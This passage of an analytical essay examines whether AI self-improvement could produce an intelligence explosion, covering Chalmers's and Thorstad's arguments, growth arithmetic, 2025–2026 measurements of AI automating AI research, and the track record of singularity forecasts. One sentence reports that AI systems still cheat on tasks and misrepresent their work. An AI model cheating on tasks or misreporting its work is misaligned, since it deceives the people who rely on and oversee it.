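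If premise 3 fails, the other premises can all be true and intelligence may still grow very little. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 per cent above where they began, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21. In a similar case from Walsh, each improvement is half the last, and the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

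Walsh also complains that people confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies to him with Chalmers's induction and notes that the induction assumes the proportionality thesis. Walsh doubts that thesis, so the reply does not help much.

Chalmers shows that the argument can be made without treating intelligence as a single quantity. It requires one ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of the same ability, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. The argument could also fail if the second ability did not rise. For example, machines might become exceptional programmers but remain mediocre at diplomacy.

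### Four years to infinity

Premise 3 covers the size of the steps but not how long they take. At two years each, 49 steps of 10 per cent would take 98 years, which would be momentous but slow for an explosion. A runaway in time also requires the steps to get shorter. People usually expect this because machines think faster on faster hardware.

Chalmers quotes a neat version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and machines as capable as human engineers take over that work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on:

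2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. The machines become a thousand times faster about a day and a half before the four years are up, and a million times faster two minutes before. This is hyperbolic growth, with exponent k = 2 in the equation from the first section. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

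In his example, every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes h times as much work as the one before. Because the machines are twice as fast each time, each doubling takes h/2 times as much calendar time as the last.

| h (work compared with the previous doubling) | First three doublings, in years | Ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
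| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.805 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never finished |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 227 years | never finished |

Improvements can therefore get steadily harder without preventing a runaway, as long as the difficulty doesn't grow faster than the researchers' speed. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, growth is exponential. If it takes more than twice as much, growth slows, although the machines never stop improving.

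### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), makes the fullest case against premise 3. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and his five reasons for doubt all concern growth.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof falls on defenders of the singularity. They claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this implausible on its face, so he thinks it needs more support than a few suggestive considerations. He points out that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

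He is right to demand a lot of evidence for such a large claim, but a weaker claim needs less. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author argue that a weak version of the hypothesis has much better support than a strong one and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

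AI researchers did not dismiss the idea either. The 2022 working-paper version of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a 2016 survey of researchers with papers at two machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, but more than half gave a weakened form of the explosion argument a probability above 40 per cent.

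#### Harder ideas

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by devoting far more labour and money to it, because research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would still face this problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas rather than the researchers' ability.

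He is right about the trend, but his best example does not show that it would prevent a runaway. Hardware capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the work per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took only about 15 per cent more work than the one before, so h in the table would be 1.15. If the number or speed of chip designers had grown in step with the chips, progress would have run away. It did not, because people did most of the designing and their number could not double every two years.

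*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to AI software. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The test uses r, the returns to research effort. If AI systems did all the research and r were above 1, their growing workforce would outpace the rising difficulty of the research, and progress would accelerate.

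Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. These values correspond to an h of roughly 1.8 to 1.4. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. They warn that the data are limited and the model is stylised.

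#### Bottlenecks

The assumption that no other bottleneck appears is a big one. In an example Thorstad borrows from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the last tenth could be several things.

One constraint is experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute, and even a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research compute on experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent on final training runs.

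According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, a model can get around this by generating its own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. AI research is closer to programming, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether the change helped.

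Some tasks may resist automation, such as judging which problems are worth working on. Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress of this kind could cause a "growth spurt" that then dies out. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, the overall efficiency, A, is ½. If AI improves only the second process, tenfold, A rises to 0.91. Even if AI improves that process without limit, A only approaches 1, so it never more than doubles. Progress takes off again only if AI also learns to improve the first process.

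Waiting is a different kind of bottleneck. A large training run can take three months or more, however fast the researchers think. If every doubling in Yudkowsky's example took at least three months, the series would be 2, 1, ½, ¼, ¼, ¼ and so on, and ten doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of four. Speed would never become infinite, so there would be no mathematical singularity, but it would eventually grow sixteenfold every year, which most people would still call an explosion. Developers can also avoid some of the waiting by improving an existing model after its main training, although nobody knows how far that can go.

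#### Physical limits

Thorstad also argues that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces too much heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence. But if the limits are far above the human level, machines could still surpass us. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought us close to the upper bound, and Good's argument does not require unlimited growth. Physical limits are therefore a good objection to a literal "singularity", but a much weaker objection to the claim that machines could far surpass people.

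#### Hardware and intelligence

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

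Part of this disagreement is about which scale to use. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

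Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to find a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is now a reasonable candidate. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems carry out AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Going from ten seconds to ten hours is a 3,600-fold increase. But a task that takes ten times as long is not obviously ten times as hard, so this measure does not settle premise 3 either. It would be better to measure directly how much a more capable AI speeds up the creation of the next one.

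### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad finds no such evidence in the work of the two philosophers who have argued for an intelligence explosion at greatest length. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

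Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains stay proportional through many rounds of self-improvement. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines, and it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

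These criticisms seem right. They show that Chalmers had little evidence for the thesis, not that the thesis is false, and he claimed only a prima facie case for it.

Bostrom's argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts from a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the machine does the designing, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic.

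In the working paper, Thorstad goes through Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify an emulated brain, give a machine more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three would help but sees no reason to think they would help enough. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that machines might turn their general reasoning to improving themselves. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

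Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because maintaining the rate of doubling eventually took eighteen times as much research. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising.

This conclusion does not follow, because recalcitrance is effort per unit, while the eighteenfold increase is in effort per doubling. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. Over 21 doublings, hardware capacity grew about two-million-fold, so the effort per additional unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000, nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed.

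Thorstad's other, more serious objection is that Bostrom's argument requires intelligence, not just hardware, to have doubled on schedule. If intelligence instead grew with the logarithm of hardware, as software does in Vinge's half-serious law, then the effort per unit of intelligence really did rise eighteenfold, and Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

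AI systems now do much of the work of building AI, so people can begin to measure the feedback itself. Many of the figures come from the companies. Chan and colleagues pass on two from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models:

- AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.
- The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

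Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work in the second figure. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in almost all technical work.

The amount by which AI speeds up research differs from its share of the work. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74 times as fast, an increase of 35 per cent. The real effect could be larger, because cheap AI labour makes it worth trying things nobody would otherwise try. It could also be smaller, because people have to check the results. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

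Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, try to estimate the strength of the feedback. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

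The direct effect measures how much existing algorithms help or hinder the discovery of further improvements. The product in brackets describes the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. A modest change in the strength of these two links can decide whether progress slows or accelerates. With invented numbers, a direct effect of 0.4 and two links of 0.7 each give 0.4 + 0.49 = 0.89, so progress slows. If both links rise to 0.8, the total is 1.04 and progress accelerates.

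They then estimate how close AI research is to this threshold, measuring AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent since AI coding agents were launched. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although the loops appear to be strengthening.

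This is the most direct evidence on premise 3 so far, but it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The two papers mean different things by an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it whenever AI compresses years of progress into months, which could happen without any runaway. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the compute available to one leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even if diminishing returns then set in, a large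 jump could come first.

A runaway in AI research would not necessarily spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, for example because good data on practical work remained scarce. This is a modern form of Chalmers's worry that better programmers might be no better at diplomacy. But revenue from better AI pays for more chips, which could relieve the shortage of compute even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself.

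More recent predictions are bolder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This forecast does not replace a measurement of the feedback.

Superhuman intelligence alone is not enough to produce a runaway. A machine could surpass every human researcher and make a burst of discoveries, then slow down because each further improvement took more than twice the work of the last, or because it had to wait for chips and experiments. Superhuman intelligence would be enough if research ability kept growing faster than the problems got harder, waits for chips and experiments no longer held it back, and neither people nor machines stopped the process. The estimates of r give some support to the first condition, but they describe a world in which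 AI does all the research, and researchers have so far measured only systems that still depend on people.

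## Where the horizon of a few decades came from, and how it has fared

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not set a date. Good's steps would work as well in 2400 as in 1965, provided somebody had built the first machine by then. The expectation that superhuman intelligence would arrive within a few decades began separately, as guesswork among early AI researchers. It faded in the 1970s and later came back, supported by a calculation.

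Forecasters have dated four different things: the means (usually a computer as powerful as a brain), human-level AI, superhuman intelligence, and the singularity itself. Someone can consistently expect the means in 2020 and the singularity in 2100 or never.

### The first guesses

Good's best-known date is for superhuman intelligence. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which gave them 35 years. He had guessed before, and he guessed again. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected the others:

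- In 1959 Good expected a "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which means between about 1972 and 1989.
- In 1962 his guess was 1978, at a cost of somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion.
- In 1970 it was about 1994, give or take ten years.

Over 11 years, then, Good pushed his central guess back by 15 years. In 1962 he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only the last million or so were spent in human form, so most of the difficulty must lie in building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought getting from the lizard to the baby would mainly cost money, and getting from there to a baby Newton would cost only a little more. This argument ranks the difficulties but does not estimate how many years they would take to overcome, and Good introduced the date with "for what it is worth".

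Other founders of the field were hopeful too. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1960 Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser warns that later writers exaggerate some of this optimism. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The most notorious forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

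In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 per cent, thought it would take more than 50 years.

Optimism then faded. By 1977 John McCarthy, another founder, was saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and would take between five and 500 years. The search that Muehlhauser used found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their forecasts by extending the growth of computing power until it matched the brain.

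### Vinge's thirty years

In a single sentence, Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created within thirty years. In the abstract of the 1993 paper, he made a slightly weaker claim, that people would have the technological means to create it by then.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge responded by naming calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 he added that he still found the range reasonable.

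Naming the years answers half of Platt's complaint, because a forecast that ends in 2030 can fail, unlike a forecast of "thirty years from now" that people renew every few years. But Platt's remark also raises the question of why anyone should trust this forecast when the earlier ones had been wrong. To answer that, Vinge could only point to the hardware, which by 1993 was much closer to the power of a brain than it had been in 1963.

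People disagreed about how close superhuman intelligence was. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is almost the same, though he does not say he based it on this estimate.

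If he did, he left too little time for programming. He thought the software would probably involve "lots of false starts", so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. Someone who expects hardware to match the brain between 2002 and 2032, and further delay after that, should not be surprised if such machines arrive in 2040.

Vinge's range covers only the arrival of superhuman intelligence, not the speed of the transition. In the soft takeoff he described in 2003, a superhuman mind could appear in 2030 and the transition to superhuman control could still be going on in 2130.

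### How to calculate a date

The method is easiest to follow in Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he makes a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second the human brain performs.
2. Find the speed of the best existing computer.
3. Count how many doublings separate the two, and multiply by the time that each doubling takes.

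Bostrom uses two estimates of the brain's processing speed. The higher one counts signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections (synapses) each, each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks the true figure cannot be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal stands out from the noise.

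The lower estimate comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The paper starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers have written programs that do roughly the same job. A retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and to detect edges and movement at every point. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this for one point, so a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

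Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated speed. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which brains did not evolve to play. The check is weak because there is no independent estimate of that fraction.

The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If R is the power required, C the current power and T the doubling time, the waiting time is

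t = T × log₂(R / C)

For the lower estimate, R / C is about 67, which is 6.1 doublings. At 18 months each, they take about nine years, so the hardware should arrive around the beginning of 2007. For the higher estimate, R / C is about 67,000, which is 16 doublings or 24 years, so the hardware should arrive around the beginning of 2022. The table adds other doubling times and a requirement a thousand times Bostrom's higher estimate.

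| Operations a second required | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10²⁰ | 26.0 | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

Assuming doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom's own dates are 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the higher. These are up to two years later than this simple calculation gives, and they apply to the world's best supercomputers. He allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers had machines as powerful.

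Moravec used the same lower figure for the brain but gave a later date, the 2020s, because he was predicting a cheaper machine. He thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". In his view, humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the computer inside cost about $1,000. The two men's dates could therefore differ by more than a decade even if they agreed completely about brains and computer chips.

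### Why the answer is so often a few decades

At an 18-month doubling time, a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by only 15 years. The date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, so each factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings, or five years. Even in Vinge's worst case, where the computers of 1992 were ten billion times too weak, the wait would be about 50 years if hardware kept doubling at that rate.

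The method would give a date 200 years away only if the brain were about 10⁴⁰ times as powerful as the best computer of the day. No estimate of the brain's power comes close to that. So anyone who accepts the method and expects steady doubling will get a date within a lifetime or so, almost regardless of which estimate they use.

Uncertainty about the brain therefore has a fairly small effect on the hardware dates. A change in the doubling time has a much larger one. If it rises from 12 months to 24, the wait doubles, and if the doubling stops, there may be no date at all. Bostrom did not think Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, which took him to 2012, so the dates for his higher estimate lie outside the period in which he trusted the trend. Moravec was more confident. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were near their limits, and chips had then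 improved even faster.

The method also connects the two added elements, superhuman intelligence and a near-term date. Ulam's "ever accelerating progress" does not lead to any particular threshold, so it includes no event whose date people could predict. Once the singularity depends on a machine that matches or exceeds a brain, people can measure how far away that machine is, at least in computing power. Heinz von Foerster derived a date without such a machine, 13 November 2026, from the growth of the world's population, but the horizon of Vinge, Bostrom and Moravec depends on one.

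### The missing software

Bostrom's lower hardware forecast came true. In a postscript of October 2005, he reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well above Moravec's estimate for the brain. The speed of the fastest computers had doubled about every 13 months since he wrote the paper. But Blue Gene/L was not intelligent, and Bostrom notes that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

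One could reply that the estimate was too low. The Blue Brain project planned to simulate neurons in fine detail, and Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his higher figure. By the arithmetic above, this would add less than 12 years. But the method is weak if nobody knows what level of detail matters, because then nobody can tell when the hardware is sufficient, and a forecaster can always raise the requirement after a disappointment.

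The other possibility is that hardware alone was never enough. Bostrom had estimated separately for software that neuroscience would discover the brain's main learning principles by about 2012, which he called "a wild guess". He reasoned that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, looks like a general learning device with little built-in knowledge. When experimenters sent visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If a few learning rules can do such different jobs, programmers may need to discover only those rules.

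He was partly right about the direction AI would take, since he expected progress from networks that learn, with little hand-coded knowledge. But he thought backpropagation, a method for adjusting the connections in such a network, did not scale well beyond a few thousand artificial neurons, and developers now use it to train very large networks. A forecaster can apparently foresee the general approach and still misjudge which method will make it work, which is a good reason to put wide margins on any date predicted for software.

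Moravec's better argument for leaving software out was that it tends to follow hardware. In his experience of computer vision, machines could follow a white line at a million instructions a second, complex grey patches at ten million, and a road at a hundred million. Programs that read printed text began to work well at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached ten million instructions a second. More power also let programs learn from examples, which reduced the programmers' work.

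This pattern would also explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Bostrom quotes Moravec's observation that AI researchers had worked at about a million instructions a second for several decades. Computers became cheaper, but budgets shrank just as quickly, from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. If the field had never had more computing power than an insect, its failures are weak evidence of what it could do with the power of a human brain.

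The defence is reasonable, but it relies on a long extrapolation. Moravec's examples of vision stop at ten billion instructions a second, where he admits the data fades, and his estimate for the brain is ten thousand times higher. The examples also come from perception, and he assumes that reasoning and planning will follow the same pattern.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish two kinds of progress, "grind" and "insight". Grind comes from many people putting in time and money, and it is fairly predictable. Moore's law is their best example. Insight depends on a new idea, and its timing is hard to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when a famous problem will be solved. A forecast such as "Moore's law hence AI" treats AI as pure grind, so it is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed.

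They cite Bostrom's paper as an example of this type, which is a little unfair, because he spends a large part of it on that question. But he based his hardware dates on decades of measurements and his software date on a guess, and an arrival date that depends on both cannot be more reliable than the guess. Bostrom came to a similar view. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline a case, that one could also outline a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

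### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil predicts separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. In an interview with Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincingly imitating a human in conversation, and could do basically anything a human can. He expects the singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil kept to this schedule in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to the Next Big Idea Club's summary of his main points, AI will reach human level by 2029 and immediately go far beyond it, and people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

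In Kurzweil's account, machines become superhuman about 16 years before the singularity, whereas for Vinge the singularity is the arrival of the superhuman mind. So a reader of Vinge who expects superhuman machines in 2030 and a reader of Kurzweil who expects the singularity in 2045 may disagree only about what "singularity" means.

The gap also suggests a fairly gradual process. If people start from roughly the present human level in 2029, a millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, or about one every ten months. This is faster than Moore's law but is steady exponential growth, unlike the runaway in Yudkowsky's example.

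Kurzweil's grounds are broader than Bostrom's. Armstrong and Sotala explain that he puts biological evolution, technology and computing into a single accelerating series and builds a model from it to predict when the singularity will occur. Moore's law is still a key input, so his dates largely share the strengths and weaknesses of the hardware method.

| Forecast | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
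| Good, 1965 | Superhuman intelligence | By 2000, more probably than not |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, and with it the singularity | 2005 to 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The means: a supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2004 to 2024 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman intelligence | By about 2033 (a case, not a firm forecast) |
| Moravec, 1998 | The means: the same power for about $1,000 | 2020s |
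| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Sceptics have explanations for these dates that do not involve hardware. One is that a forecast of about twenty years suits the forecaster, because the date is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Another is the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007. It holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die.

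Armstrong and Sotala tested both on 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Two researchers had gathered these for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

The 95 predictions offer some support for the twenty-year explanation. About a third of them, 34, gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The rest varied widely, and forecasts were often fifty years apart.

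Armstrong and Sotala suspected that a psychological bias explained why predictions clustered at about twenty years away. But extrapolating from hardware trends could produce the same cluster without any bias. In 1998 Bostrom used this method to get dates 6 to 26 years away, and explained his reasoning in full. The cluster alone is therefore not enough to tell whether forecasters were protecting their reputations or extrapolating from the same trend.

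The Maes–Garreau law did worse. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The research group AI Impacts later removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection and added a few predictions, which left 65. If people predicted that AI would arrive in time to save them, older forecasters should expect it much sooner. But in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero.

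These tests use predictions of human-level AI, but the law was originally about predictions that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes looked at people who had publicly made such predictions, and reportedly each of them expected it to happen at around their own seventieth birthday. Nobody kept the data, and Kelly's own small search for predictions of the singularity supported only the weaker claim that many people expect it within their lifetime.

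AI Impacts notes that mind copying or a singularity might save a person from death, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. Wishful thinking could therefore affect dates for the singularity more than dates for AI. Kurzweil is the obvious candidate for this bias, since he hopes to live long enough for medicine to outpace ageing, and TIME reports that he takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances. His hopes are a reason to check his arguments instead of relying on his authority, though they are not evidence against his dates.

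The best-known finding of the 2012 study, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not include a column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that there was an error.

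Grace published a new breakdown by Armstrong, based on the forecasters' occupations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers are those who work directly on human-level AI.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

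These percentages are based on small numbers of people, but the groups look different. Those who had chosen to work on human-level AI, or to write about the future, expected such AI soonest. They may know more, or their optimism may have led them into the work, but the data are insufficient to distinguish these explanations.

Many of the forecasters also knew each other. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had links to the futurists' circle, which may have affected which predictions they found.

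AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. The survey answers were roughly a decade later, though about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. People who think AI is a century away have little reason to announce it, so the published horizon of a few decades was probably somewhat shorter than that of the field as a whole at the time.

All these data end in the early 2010s, before there were AI systems that did much of the work of building AI. They are evidence about how people arrived at their dates and a reason to distrust narrow ranges, but they have little bearing on whether a forecast that takes today's systems into account is right.

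### Which dates have passed

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. None had been built by 2004 either, when the range of his 1970 guess ended. His date of 1978 and his range of 1972 to 1989 were also too early. A single miss would not count for much, since "more probable than not" allows for almost an even chance of being wrong, but he missed repeatedly and always in the same direction.

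Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. His phrase "during the next 30 years" covered the period to 2023, but he gave the range up to 2030 as the precise version, so it is fair to judge him by that. As of October 2026, about four years of that range remain. AI systems can now do some expert research work but not all of it, so the present evidence does not settle whether his prediction will hold.

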